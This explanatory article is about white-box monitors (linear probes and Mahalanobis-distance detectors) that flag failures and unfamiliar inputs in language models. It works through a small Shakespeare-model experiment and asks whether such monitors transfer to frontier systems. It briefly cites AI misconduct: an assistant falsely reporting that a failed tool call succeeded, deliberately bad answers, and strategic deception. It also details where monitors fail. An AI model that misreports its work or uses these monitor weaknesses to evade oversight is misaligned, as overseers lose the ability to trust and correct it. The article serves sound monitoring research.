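# Transfer of white-box failure and distribution-shift monitors from small language models to frontier systems

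## What a white-box monitor reads and what it is meant to detect

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. A white-box monitor is a much smaller program that reads the numbers inside a model while the model runs, and raises an alarm when they suggest that the model is about to fail or that its input is unusual. A black-box monitor reads only the text that enters and leaves the model.

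Researchers find white-box monitors easiest to build and check on small models, which they can run many thousands of times on modest hardware. Demand for the monitors is greatest for frontier systems, meaning the most capable models of their time together with the software through which companies deploy them. Whether a monitor carries over from small models to frontier systems depends on what it reads and what its alarm is supposed to mean. The literature is imprecise about the meaning of the alarm, which causes a good deal of confusion.

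### Tokens, loss and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single bytes. At each position in a text it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, as a candidate for what comes next. Training adjusts the model so that the token which really did come next gets more probability. The per-token loss measures how badly one such prediction went:

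loss = −log p(true token)

With natural logarithms, the loss is 0 when the model gives the true token a probability of 1, 0.69 when it gives 0.5, and 4.6 when it gives 0.01. Computing the loss requires the true token, so it can serve as a label afterwards but not as a live alarm. *DOWSING*, an open-source teaching project by daviskeene that builds monitors for a tiny model, uses the loss this way to define "trouble", meaning a token on which the model is about to do badly.

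Entropy can be computed without knowing the true token. It is H = −Σ p log p, summed over the vocabulary, and it is low when the model puts most of its probability on one token and high when it spreads the probability out. Entropy and the highest single probability are the usual measures of output confidence. If a model continues "The capital of Australia is" with 0.95 on Sydney and 0.05 on Canberra, its entropy is 0.20 and its loss on the correct word is 3.0. A model that split its probability evenly between the two cities would have a higher entropy, 0.69, but a lower loss, also 0.69. A competence failure is a wrong or poor result on a task the model was trying to do. A confident error is a competence failure that output confidence does not reveal, such as the first model's answer of Sydney.

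A model can have high loss without making an error, for example when the next word in a novel is a surname it could not have predicted. When a model writes its own answer, there is no true next token to compare against, so researchers grade the finished answer instead, for instance by running code against its tests or by comparing a name with a reference list.

A language model passes its input through a stack of layers to produce probabilities. It first turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Each layer then computes an update from the current vectors and adds it to them. This running sum is called the residual stream. Its value after layer ℓ at token t is an activation, which *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (Shaheen and Mendelson, 2026) writes as h with the subscripts ℓ and t. Llama 3.1 8B, a model with eight billion parameters, has 32 layers, and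 each of its activations contains 4,096 numbers. Anyone building a monitor therefore has to choose which layers and tokens to read. A common choice is the last token of the question, at some layer past the middle.

### Probes and how to score them

To make a linear probe, a researcher runs the model on a set of inputs, stores the activation from one layer and token each time, and labels every stored vector by what happened next: 1 for a failure, 0 for a success. Logistic regression then finds the weight vector w and the number b that best predict the labels. For a new activation h,

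score = sigmoid(w·h + b), with sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The product w·h measures how far h extends in the direction w, and the sigmoid converts w·h + b into a score between 0 and 1. With w = (1, −2), b = 0 and h = (3, 1), the sum is 1 and the score is 0.73. The probe leaves the language model unchanged. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) uses one such probe per layer to test whether, on multiple-choice questions, the activations separate correct options from incorrect ones before the model answers.

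Sometimes a method simpler than logistic regression is enough. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) averages the activations for questions that a model went on to answer correctly, then subtracts the average for questions it got wrong to obtain w. A high score predicts a correct answer, so an alarm would trigger on low scores. On six open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, 160 labelled trivia questions already gave robust results, and 2,560 did as well as the full set of 48,540.

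The standard measure of a detector is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which equals the probability that the detector scores a random failing case above a random normal one. For example, if two failing tokens score 0.9 and 0.4 and three normal tokens score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, there are six pairs of one failing and one normal token. The failing token scores higher in every pair except 0.4 and 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. *Useful Features, Backward Scores* (Saghir, 2026) states the convention that a tie counts as half a correctly ranked pair. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, 1.0 is perfect, and anything below 0.5 means that the detector ranks the cases backward.

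AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If the 0.9 became 0.61, the AUROC would still be 0.83. AUROC is therefore convenient for comparing a probe with entropy, whose scores are on different scales. However, an operator cannot determine a threshold or the number of false alarms from a good AUROC alone.

Nor does a high value reveal what the detector has picked up. Saghir adapted a published detector to tell spam messages from normal ones by the activations of a small model, and it reached 0.919. When he compared only messages of similar length, the figure dropped to 0.530. Most of the apparent skill came from the fact that spam and ordinary messages differ in length. (The matching also threw out many messages, so some of the drop may come from the change of sample.)

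### Distance from the normal

Training a probe requires examples of failure, and none exist for failures that nobody has met yet. A one-class detector is fitted only to normal examples and flags whatever lies far from them.

How far is far? The usual yardstick is the Mahalanobis distance. From the normal activations one computes the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. Then

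D² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

Suppose activations have two independent coordinates with mean μ = 0 and variances 4 and 0.25. Normal activations then typically deviate from the mean by about 2 along the first axis and about 0.5 along the second. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are at the same Euclidean distance from the mean, but D² is 2²/4 = 1 for the first point and 2²/0.25 = 16 for the second, so D is 1 and 4 respectively. The second point has a larger D because normal activations often deviate by 2 along the first axis but very rarely do so along the second.

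*AP-OOD* (2026) describes a common method for scoring whole texts. The method averages the vectors of all tokens in each text, fits μ and Σ to the averages from the training corpus, and scores each new text by its D². Two texts can have the same average, and therefore the same score, even when their individual tokens differ a great deal.

A subtler problem is that unusual inputs may lie closer to the mean than normal ones do. In the example above, suppose the unusual inputs form a tight clump around (2, 0), each with a D² of about 1. The normal points have an average D² of 2, because each dimension contributes 1 on average. If they follow a Gaussian distribution, 61 percent of them lie farther out than the clump. The detector's AUROC is then 0.39, even though the clump is visibly off-centre and easy to circle on a plot.

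Saghir uses a general rule that splits the average D² of any group into the D² of the group's centre plus a term for the spread around that centre. A group with a distant centre but little spread can therefore have a lower average D² than the normal examples. He found this with hate-speech tweets and a model of 0.6 billion parameters. He computed nine summary features from the activations, most of them tracking change from layer to layer. A linear classifier trained on labelled examples scored 0.644 on new tweets, while distance from the normal tweets, measured with the same features, scored 0.444. The same distance worked on spam, scoring 0.742. This is a problem for a detector meant to catch new kinds of input, because one cannot know beforehand which of these cases a new kind will resemble.

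### Error and unfamiliarity

Error probes are meant to detect wrong answers, while distance detectors are meant to detect unfamiliar inputs, which differ from the data used to train the model or the monitor. Researchers call this difference a distribution shift and describe the inputs as out of distribution. A model can answer incorrectly on familiar inputs and correctly on unfamiliar ones.

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
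|---|---|---|
| Familiar input | "What is 5 plus 2?", answered with 7 | An ordinary trivia question, answered wrongly with high confidence |
| Unfamiliar input | A question in Swahili, answered correctly, when all of the monitor's normal examples are in English | A request for an obscure date, answered with a different wrong date each time |

Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran a test like the Swahili case in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*. They machine-translated 500 harmless conversations into Swahili to count the false alarms caused by unfamiliar input alone. The obscure date comes from *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open model of about 600 billion parameters, was asked to answer only if it knew the date, but in three attempts it gave 03-07, 15-06 and 01-01, all wrong. Three different guesses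 suggest that it had no real memory of the date. Even this example does not fit its cell neatly, because the question is worded in an ordinary way and only the fact is rare.

Confident errors on ordinary questions do the most damage, since neither low confidence nor an unusual input reveals them. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) set out to show in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* that such errors exist. They took trivia questions that a model repeatedly answered correctly, added a harmless preamble, such as a child asking for help with a school project, and collected the questions that the model then got wrong. They also found the confidence threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. In their tests with Mistral 7B models, 10 to 40 percent of the errors were above this threshold. The preamble is arguably a distribution shift itself, but it is very mild and resembles what real users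 write.

Post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant, seems to make such errors far more common. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked five models of 7 to 14 billion parameters 22,267 factual questions before and after post-training. The number of wrong answers with an average token probability of at least 0.95 rose from between 38 and 104 per model to between 560 and 2,061. The errors were concentrated in lesser-known subjects, so many of them fall between the two rows of the table. Larger models make confident errors too. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026), a review, cites a rate of 23.4 percent for hallucinations by frontier models in medical reasoning tasks, in answers that still expressed high confidence. Confidence there means how sure the text sounds, not the token probabilities.

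Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that a detector of unfamiliar input should not be used as a rough detector of error, based on evidence from image classifiers. They define a model's scope as the set of inputs on which it gives the true answer. Replacing the model changes its scope but not the training data, or any notion of familiarity based on that data. In one of their examples, a network correctly classified 93.7 percent of the original images, 80.4 percent when their brightness was doubled, and 37.9 percent when it was quadrupled. A detector that rejected every image of doubled brightness would discard about four correct answers for each wrong one, and a detector that accepted every original image would let through the 6.3 percent that the network got wrong.

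Their argument is, if anything, stronger for language models. An image classifier that has no label for frogs must be wrong about a frog, so at least one kind of novelty guarantees an error. A language model can write any answer, so no input forces it into an error for lack of a label.

Nor can a signal that tracks the model's uncertainty replace a detector of unfamiliar inputs, because it can miss an input completely unlike the training data. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a classifier that knows only cats and dogs may call an aeroplane a dog with great confidence. Measuring distance between activations does not solve the problem. When Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs, the Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC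 of only 0.537, because the network had never needed features that tell a dog from a cat. Language models learn far richer features, so this number should not be applied to them. The same problem may well affect them, though, because activations hold what was useful in training, which need not include the difference that matters to an operator.

An input can be unfamiliar to the monitor even when it is familiar to the model. Shaheen and Mendelson write that models now train on so much of the web that it has become hard to tell which inputs are out of distribution. Saghir defines the term relative to a chosen set of reference examples, regardless of what was in the model's training data. Feng and colleagues train their own monitors on a deliberately narrow set of conversations, so that they know what the monitors' training data leaves out. By either definition, the Swahili conversations are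 out of distribution for the monitor, even if the model was trained on a great deal of Swahili.

### Competence, deception and misuse

Whether a question is within a model's competence depends partly on how the model generates its answers. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) defines the expected success rate s(π, q) as the probability that the model answers question q correctly when it generates answers by procedure π. The procedure may be to take the most likely token at every step (greedy decoding), to sample at random, or to sample five answers and keep the most common one. The fraction of correct answers among K generated answers is an estimate of this rate, so 30 correct answers in 50 attempts give an estimate of 0.6.

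Competence defined in this way can change even when the model's weights do not. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, solved 86.6 percent of a set of mathematics problems at its low reasoning setting and 92.0 percent at its high one, both with a majority vote over five answers. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a much smaller model, went from 52.5 percent with greedy decoding to 58.3 percent with the vote. Some questions therefore change their label from failure to success, and a probe trained on the old labels is then predicting the wrong thing. A single wrong answer also proves little under random sampling, since a model with a success rate of 0.9 still fails one time in ten.

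A model's ability to solve a problem is also different from how easy people find it. Lugoloobi and colleagues used competition problems with known difficulty for school students and measured how often each model solved them. Linear probes on the same activations predicted difficulty for students with a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.87, but the model's own success rate with only 0.40 to 0.64. A carelessly built monitor could easily end up detecting problems that are hard for students instead of problems the model is likely to fail.

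Misconduct is different from error. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) lists mistakes, unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies as different things that monitoring should detect. In one of the test sets by Feng and colleagues, an assistant calls a software function, the call fails, and the assistant tells the user that it succeeded. If the assistant could see the error message and was able to report it, it lacked honesty rather than skill. Misuse can occur without any error. If a user tricks a model into giving correct instructions for something dangerous, even a perfect error probe would not flag the answer.

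A model that makes an honest arithmetic mistake has not deceived anyone. Cases are harder to classify when the text alone doesn't show whether the model made a mistake or was deceptive. If an assistant reports that a failed function call succeeded, it may have misread the error message, or it may have recognized the error and misreported it. A deliberately bad answer also looks like incompetence, but it does not meet the definition of a competence failure because the model was not trying to succeed.

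Feng and colleagues frame the practical division as two questions about a conversation, "is this safe?" and "is this something I've seen before?", and propose raising an alarm if the answer to either is no. This is a sensible way to catch new kinds of misconduct, but unfamiliarity is not a measure of misconduct or error.

### Why read activations at all

One reason is that the model has to compute its activations anyway, and a linear probe adds only a single dot product. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained theirs on 10,000 stored activations in under three minutes on an ordinary processor. Nearly all of their computing time went into running the language models to collect the activations.

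Another is timing, because the activation at the last token of a prompt exists before the first token of the answer. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports that a linear probe on this activation predicted whether a model's code would pass its tests, with an AUROC of 0.881, compared with 0.657 for prompt length alone. An operator can act on such a warning before the model answers. Lugoloobi and colleagues used their probes to choose which of several models should handle each question, and on one mathematics benchmark they matched the best single model at up to 70 percent lower cost.

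The most interesting reason is that activations may hold information the output omits. Entropy reduces thousands of numbers to one, which leaves room for activations to hold more. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) summarises work by Gekhman and colleagues in which a model systematically failed to write the correct answer to a factual question even though its internal representations ranked that answer first. This possibility matters more as other evidence becomes weaker. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find that many of the properties that let overseers follow an agent through its actions and written reasoning are weakening.

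Activations that could carry a signal of error do not necessarily carry one. The trivia probes of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also worked on questions about cities and birth years, but did little better than chance on school mathematics problems. Huang and colleagues translated the intermediate activations of Mistral-7B into next-token probabilities, layer by layer, and found that confident errors and confident correct answers settled in the same late layers, with no early sign to tell them apart. Their method shows only the next-token predictions that can be read from the activations, and a trained probe can use directions that this method misses.

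## A small experiment that can be checked from end to end

The *DOWSING* project tests whether a tiny language model's activations predict trouble better than its output confidence does. Its author, daviskeene, published it as a code repository with exercises for people starting out in AI safety research. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 helped write the test code and review the method. The project is one person's teaching experiment, so its results carry about as much weight as those of a good class exercise.

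The main attraction of a small experiment is that one person can inspect and rerun all of it, including the data, training, labels, activations and scoring. The result can still be wrong, and rerunning the same code with the same random seed will reproduce any mistakes. But anyone who doubts the result can change one thing, rerun the code and see whether the result changes.

### A model that reads bytes

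The model is a six-layer GPT trained on Tiny Shakespeare, a text file of about one megabyte, using nanoGPT, Andrej Karpathy's compact program for training small GPT-style models. Training a six-layer model on this text with nanoGPT's standard settings takes about three minutes on one data-centre GPU. For every token, the test code stores the loss, the entropy, the highest probability and the residual-stream activation after each layer, so an auditor can trace a false alarm to a single letter in a play.

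daviskeene then compares several detectors with output entropy. They include linear probes, the Mahalanobis distance and the plain length of the activation vector. An approximate Bayesian version of the probe scored below 0.5 on shifted text, and the project's summary lists it openly as a dead end.

The model uses the 256 possible byte values as its tokens, and each ordinary English character takes up one byte. Tiny Shakespeare has 1,115,394 characters but only 65 different ones, according to the model card *nanoGPT* for a similar small model. A vocabulary of just those 65 would have no equals sign or parenthesis, so the model could not take most Python code as input. With bytes, it can take every shifted text as input, and no detector can succeed by spotting a special token for unknown characters.

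However, the model accepts some bytes that were absent from its training data, such as the equals sign, and their novelty alone may produce unusual activations. A probe could then detect Python from its punctuation. An auditor could test for this by deleting every byte that doesn't appear in Shakespeare from the shifted texts and measuring how far the detectors' scores fall. Shuffled Shakespeare doesn't have this problem because it contains only bytes that appeared in training.

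### High loss within Shakespeare

The cleanest of the three tests uses only Shakespeare that the model did not train on. A token counts as trouble if its loss exceeds a threshold. The code sets this threshold from the probe's training tokens alone, so the test tokens cannot influence it. A probe on layer 4 reached an AUROC of 0.779, compared with 0.656 for entropy.

Entropy is a slightly soft opponent here. It equals the average loss the model would have if its own probabilities were correct, whereas the label depends on whether the loss crosses a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 2, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.135. A model that splits its probability evenly between two letters has an entropy of 0.69 and expects never to cross the threshold. A model that gives one letter 0.9 and ten others 0.01 each has a lower entropy, 0.56, yet expects to cross it one time in ten. Entropy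 ranks these two cases the wrong way round. Adding up the probability of all bytes below 0.135 would rank them correctly, and it needs only the model's output. Anyone who reruns the model can add this baseline. (A stricter test removes everything predictable from output confidence from the probe's score.)

The project also doesn't control for a token's position in the window, the stretch of text that the model processes at once. The first bytes of a window have little or no context before them. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) reports that loss falls roughly as a power law with position. *Forgetting Transformer* (2025) explains that if the text has no position bias, this fall shows how much the model uses the additional context. Since nanoGPT adds a position vector to each token's vector before the first layer, a probe can learn to give high scores near the start of the window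 regardless of the text.

Position may explain only a small part of the probe's lead. A power law drops steeply and then flattens, so most of the effect should fall on the first few bytes, where entropy is probably high too. This is a guess, but controlling for position would take little compute. Sun and Kazakov (2026), in *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams*, ran such a control on Qwen3-32B while it acted as a customer-service agent. Their probe predicted whether the output of one software call supplied an input to a later one, and scored 0.869. A baseline using only five numbers that described the order of the calls scored 0.792. The activations therefore added about 0.08 (95 percent confidence interval 0.03 to 0.13), and most of the probe's apparent skill was available from position alone.

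For Shakespeare, the equivalent rerun would score a detector that uses only position, then compare the probe with entropy among tokens at similar positions. I would be even more curious about position within a word, because the next letter after "kingdo" is nearly certain, while the first letter of a new word is hard to guess.

A probe could score well by detecting that the previous byte was a space. A baseline that reads only the last few bytes would measure how much of the 0.779 comes from such spelling cues. Sun and Kazakov made a similar check with a detector that used tool names, overlapping strings and position. It reached 0.830, and the activations added 0.039.

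### Five kinds of strange text

For the other two tests, daviskeene made five kinds of text unlike the training data: Python code, modern prose, repeated text, Shakespeare with its words shuffled, and Shakespeare with its characters shuffled. In the easier test, the probe trains on examples of all five kinds and is then tested on separating new examples of them from normal Shakespeare. A layer-5 probe scored 0.879, while entropy scored only 0.566.

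Pooling the five kinds of strange text may explain part of entropy's poor result. Repetition can make text easier to predict, which lowers entropy, while shuffling the characters should raise it. If some strange texts score below Shakespeare and others above it, these differences cancel when all the texts are ranked together. Separate entropy scores for each kind would show whether this happened.

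The test also makes the probe look better than it is, because the probe only has to recognise five particular kinds of text, not detect unfamiliar text in general. Worse, the Python, the prose and the repeated text are templates that the code repeats to fill the space. Windows cut from this text can be near copies of each other, so almost the same window may appear in both training and testing. To fix this, the project's next steps already include sampling real Python files and real prose and removing duplicates across the split.

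A second useful rerun would fit the same probe to an untrained nanoGPT with random weights. Even random layers pass on a good deal of information about the input bytes, which might be enough to detect Python. If the untrained model also scored near 0.879, that score would be little evidence of what the trained model had learned. In Sun and Kazakov's experiment, adding activations from a randomly initialised model to position lowered the score to 0.738.

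The same inflation of test scores occurs with much larger models and real data. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B activations to detect malicious prompts, using 18 datasets. On new prompts from familiar datasets, the AUROC was 0.997. When Fomin left each dataset out of training in turn and tested on it, the pooled AUROC fell to 0.912. A separate classifier, using the same kind of activations, identified a prompt's source dataset 89.1 percent of the time. Eleven of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely benign, so for those, identifying the dataset was enough to determine the label. Fomin does not claim that this shortcut causes the whole gap, because removing 14 suspicious features from a related classifier barely changed its score.

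### Leaving one kind out

The held-out shift test checks whether a probe can detect a kind of shifted text that it was not trained on. With five kinds of shifted text, the researcher trains five probes, each on normal text and four of the kinds, and tests each probe on the remaining kind mixed with fresh normal text. Reporting the five scores separately is best, because an average can hide a complete failure on one kind. The procedure does not depend on model size. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) uses the same rotation, training on four datasets and testing on a fifth, for 15 models with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters.

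In DOWSING, the probes beat entropy on four of the five held-out kinds and failed on shuffled characters. Mahalanobis distance, fitted only to activations from normal text, did better than the trained probe on the hardest unseen kinds.

A small example shows how a probe can miss a shift that a distance detector catches. Suppose normal activations scatter around (0, 0) with a variance of 1 along each axis, and the four training shifts all lie near (3, 0). The probe's weight vector will point along the first axis. If the fifth shift lies near (0, 3), the probe gives it about the same score as the centre of the normal text. But its squared Mahalanobis distance is about 9, against an average of 2 for normal points, so the distance detector flags it easily.

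Four wins out of five is weak evidence that the probe is better than entropy. If the two were equally good and each comparison were an independent coin toss, the probe would still win at least four times in 19 percent of cases. The kinds also overlap. Three of them contain tiled or repeated text, so a probe trained on two of these might recognise the third by its repetitiveness. Fomin warns more generally that leaving out one dataset understates how much performance drops in real use when the datasets were built the same way. An auditor could hold out all the repetitive kinds together, and then run the test again with non-repetitive text.

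The Mahalanobis distance does not always work this well. In Fomin's tests on unseen datasets, a detector of this type was 5.8 percentage points less accurate than the trained probe. Saghir's distance detector ranked ironic tweets backward, as it had hateful ones. Distance from ordinary tweets scored 0.435 on the ironic tweets, while a classifier trained on labelled examples with the same features scored 0.614. Rankings of such detectors are also fragile in older work on image classifiers. *Why Out-of-Distribution Detection Experiments Are Not Reliable*, by Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski, shows that detection scores are unstable across variants of the same network architecture.

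Five types of detector and six layers make thirty combinations, and the one that scores best on the test data will look better than it really is. A fair rerun would use only the four training kinds to choose the detector and layer, then test that choice once on the fifth.

### How far the numbers might move

All of these results come from one trained model and one split of the data. Changing the random seed changes the model's initial weights and the order of its training text, which produces a somewhat different model. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) studied ten training runs at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. Probes for seven linguistic tasks gave similar results across seeds. Models trained with different seeds agreed only moderately on individual multiple-choice answers, at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.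 Two of the largest models were outliers whose loss had spiked during training.

If a tiny Shakespeare model behaves similarly, a new seed would change which bytes have high loss more than it would change the AUROC. The gap between 0.879 and 0.566 would very probably remain, but a narrow win on one held-out kind could reverse. Repeating the experiment with ten models and several data splits, with new probes for each, would show how much the results vary. At a few minutes per model, this would take an afternoon.

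The project also gives no confidence intervals. Calculating them takes some care, because neighbouring bytes are not independent evidence. A window with an unusual name in it may contain a whole run of high-loss bytes. For a simple proportion, the effective sample size is

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of tokens, m the number per window and ρ the correlation between tokens in the same window. With 100 windows of 256 bytes and a correlation of just 0.05, the 25,600 tokens are worth only about 1,860 independent ones. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, found in simulations that formula-based intervals for grouped texts are accurate only after such an adjustment, together with a correction to the degrees of freedom.

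Because AUROC is not a simple proportion, the auditor can estimate the interval by bootstrapping over windows. They draw as many windows as the test set contains, with replacement, and keep all the tokens in each. They then calculate the AUROC of the probe and of entropy on this sample and record the difference. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95 percent of the differences forms the interval. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) uses 20,000 such samples to measure what activations add to an error detector.

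Resampling single tokens instead of windows would make the interval far too narrow. *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data* (2025) shows a similar effect in a test of whether models had trained on certain books. Resampling whole books gave very wide intervals, and resampling paragraphs pooled across books gave much narrower ones. Even a bootstrap over windows leaves out the variation between seeds, because it reuses the predictions of one trained model.

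Finally, the probes show only correlation. The layer-4 probe finds a direction in the activations that correlates with high loss, but the model may not use that direction to predict the next byte. To test this, an auditor could add a multiple of the probe's weight vector to the residual stream and compare the change in loss with the effect of a random vector of the same length. In a related intervention, Sun and Kazakov replaced activations with those from another conversation. Their probe's readings at a later point changed accordingly, but the agent still chose the same tool. An alarm can work without a causal link as long as the correlation persists, but without that link there is less reason to expect the correlation to persist in a model with different training.

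## What could carry over from a small model to a large one

A probe built for a tiny Shakespeare model cannot run unchanged on a frontier system. Its weight vector has one number for each number in an activation, and larger models usually have longer activations. Qwen2.5, Alibaba's family of open models, uses 896 numbers per activation at half a billion parameters and 3,584 at 7 billion, so a probe built for the smaller model cannot score the larger model's activations. Researchers still write that monitors "transfer" between models, which can mean four different things.

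### Four meanings of transfer

The procedure for building and testing a monitor transfers if the same steps work on the larger model. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) fitted the same type of logistic-regression probe to the last token of the prompt in Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Every model needed a newly trained probe, so only the procedure carried over, not the probe's weights.

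A finding transfers if a comparison between methods comes out the same way on the larger model. In daviskeene's experiment, a one-class detector coped better than a trained probe with the hardest unseen shifts. Feng and colleagues found something similar with guard models, which are language models fine-tuned to sort conversations into safe and unsafe. Adding the Mahalanobis distance to a guard of 9 billion parameters raised the average detection rate for unseen kinds of misconduct from 38.8 to 44.8 percent. They report consistent gains from such combinations across models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. This matches daviskeene's result only loosely, because they added the distance to a trained classifier instead of comparing the two, and they measured it in the guard's activations, not the monitored assistant's. In Fomin's tests on malicious prompts, the trained probe did better. A researcher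 can therefore repeat a procedure exactly on a larger model and get the opposite finding.

The probe itself transfers if its weights still work after researchers translate them into the larger model's activation space. *Position* (Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues, 2025) summarises experiments that translated steering vectors in this way. Steering vectors are directions added to a model's activations to change its behaviour.

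The operating point, meaning the alarm threshold and the error rates it produces, can fail to transfer even when the model and the detector stay the same. Feng and colleagues set a threshold that flagged 1 percent of familiar, safe conversations. With the distance detector included, the same threshold flagged 98.4 percent of harmless conversations in Swahili. Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the detector's normal examples cut this to 7.6 percent, and the monitor still caught 44.8 percent of the misconduct. Changing the model can have the same effect, for example if a translated probe scores every input higher than before.

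### The argument from small to large

To get from a successful monitor on a small model to a useful one on a frontier system, one needs six premises.

1. The small model's activations carry a signal of failure. A probe that does no better on new inputs than one trained on shuffled labels would refute this, and so would a probe whose skill disappears among inputs of equal length or difficulty.

2. The signal is more than output confidence. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, found that controlling for confidence removed about 60 percent of the raw probe signal on average. If nothing remained, the premise would be false. It is not enough that confidence is the better detector, as *Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports for six of seven models above 410 million parameters, because a weaker detector can still catch errors that a stronger one misses.

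3. The signal persists in the larger model, despite the change in size and training recipe. Refuting this takes a thorough search that finds nothing at any layer, with plenty of labels. In Wu and Wei's experiments the smallest Qwen2.5 model needed about 8,200 labelled examples to cover half the distance between chance and its best score, and the largest needed only 240. A shortage of labels is therefore a weaker excuse on a large model.

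4. Someone can read the signal there, either by training a new probe or by mapping the old one. Retraining fails if the operator has no access to the activations, or cannot collect enough labelled failures from a model that seldom fails. Mapping fails if the translated probe does no better than chance.

5. The monitor also works for failures that nobody has labelled. A held-out shift test in which it misses the withheld failures counts against this. Passing such a test is weaker evidence, since the next new failure may resemble none of the ones the researcher withheld.

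6. Its alarms come early enough, and with few enough false ones. This is false if every threshold with a tolerable number of false alarms lets most failures through, or if an alarm about an agent comes after it has deleted the files.

The conclusion depends on all six premises. If each premise had a 0.9 probability of being true given the earlier ones, the probability that all six are true would be about 0.53.

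An operator who trains and tests a new probe on the large model can avoid most of this reasoning about transfer, because the test measures the signal directly. The small model then contributes only a procedure and perhaps a good guess about which detectors to try first. Using it this way is easier to defend than treating its results as evidence about the large model.

### What small models offer

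A researcher working with a small model can know the right answer to every question the monitor is used to decide. For example, if the model predicts the next byte of a Shakespeare play, the researcher can check the prediction against the text. Grading a frontier model's long answer is less certain because the grader can make mistakes.

Another advantage of small models is that researchers can train them many times. Training a frontier language model takes tens of thousands of GPUs, so nobody trains ten copies to see how much a result varies. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) describes the tradeoff in using small models, with categories from the social sciences. An experiment on small models can have good statistical validity, because researchers can train enough of them to rule out a fluke, and good internal validity, because they can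 change one part of the training and attribute the difference to it. Its weak point is external validity, which is whether the effect also holds for the model they care about.

Researchers can also inspect a small model completely and control what is unfamiliar to it. Python is certainly new to a model trained only on Shakespeare. Feng and colleagues controlled only their monitors' training data, and they still had to audit it by having a language model search samples for the failures they meant to withhold. The model usually reported matches in less than 1 percent of conversations, and most of those were false positives.

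### Proxy tasks with measurable feedback

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) explains why Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks. The team now starts from a "North Star", a goal that matters for the safety of advanced AI, and picks a proxy task, which is measurable on today's models and tracks progress towards that goal. Success on a good proxy task should make a researcher believe that the real goal is closer.

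The team's own history is the best argument for using proxy tasks. The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. It tracked how accurately the features rebuilt the activation, but in hindsight found this number hard to interpret. It learned more from a proxy task, which tested whether probes built on a few such features generalised better to out-of-distribution data. The team had expected that they would, but they mostly did not. That finding matters to anyone designing a monitor, and work on the reconstruction score would not have revealed it.

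By the team's test, AUROC on Shakespeare bytes is a poor proxy for failure monitors, because raising it from 0.78 to 0.90 would hardly make anyone trust a monitor for a coding agent. In a better proxy task, researchers would take a capable open model, withhold one kind of failure from the monitor's training, and count how many of those failures the monitor catches at a fixed false-alarm rate. Even a good proxy can mislead researchers who optimise for it too hard. The team's example is a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as a model writing that it should lie now. It would score perfectly on a benchmark full of such admissions but miss real strategic deception.

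Google DeepMind's team leaves toy models and tiny language models, such as the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 Small, off its list of "robustly useful" settings because researchers can too easily end up studying quirks that will not generalise. It does not rule such projects out, but it holds them to a higher standard. It also argues that work on models far from future systems contributes mostly methodology, since most insights about the models themselves are not directly useful.

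### Where small models mislead

Some failures do not occur in small models. daviskeene left deception out of the Shakespeare project because the model is too small to simulate it well. König and colleagues note more generally that researchers cannot use smaller models to study emergent behaviours, which appear only above a certain scale.

Other failures occur at every size, but some weaken as models grow while others get stronger. *Better and Worse with Scale* (2026) measures how strongly a distracting word in the context pulls a model towards repeating it, in logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. It compares models from Pythia, a family of open research models with a common training recipe. From the 410-million-parameter model to the 12-billion one, the pull fell from 4.85 to 2.06 when the context contained a false statement, but rose from 1.68 to 2.78 when the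 context was random. A monitor developer who looked only at the small model would overestimate the first problem in the larger model and underestimate the second.

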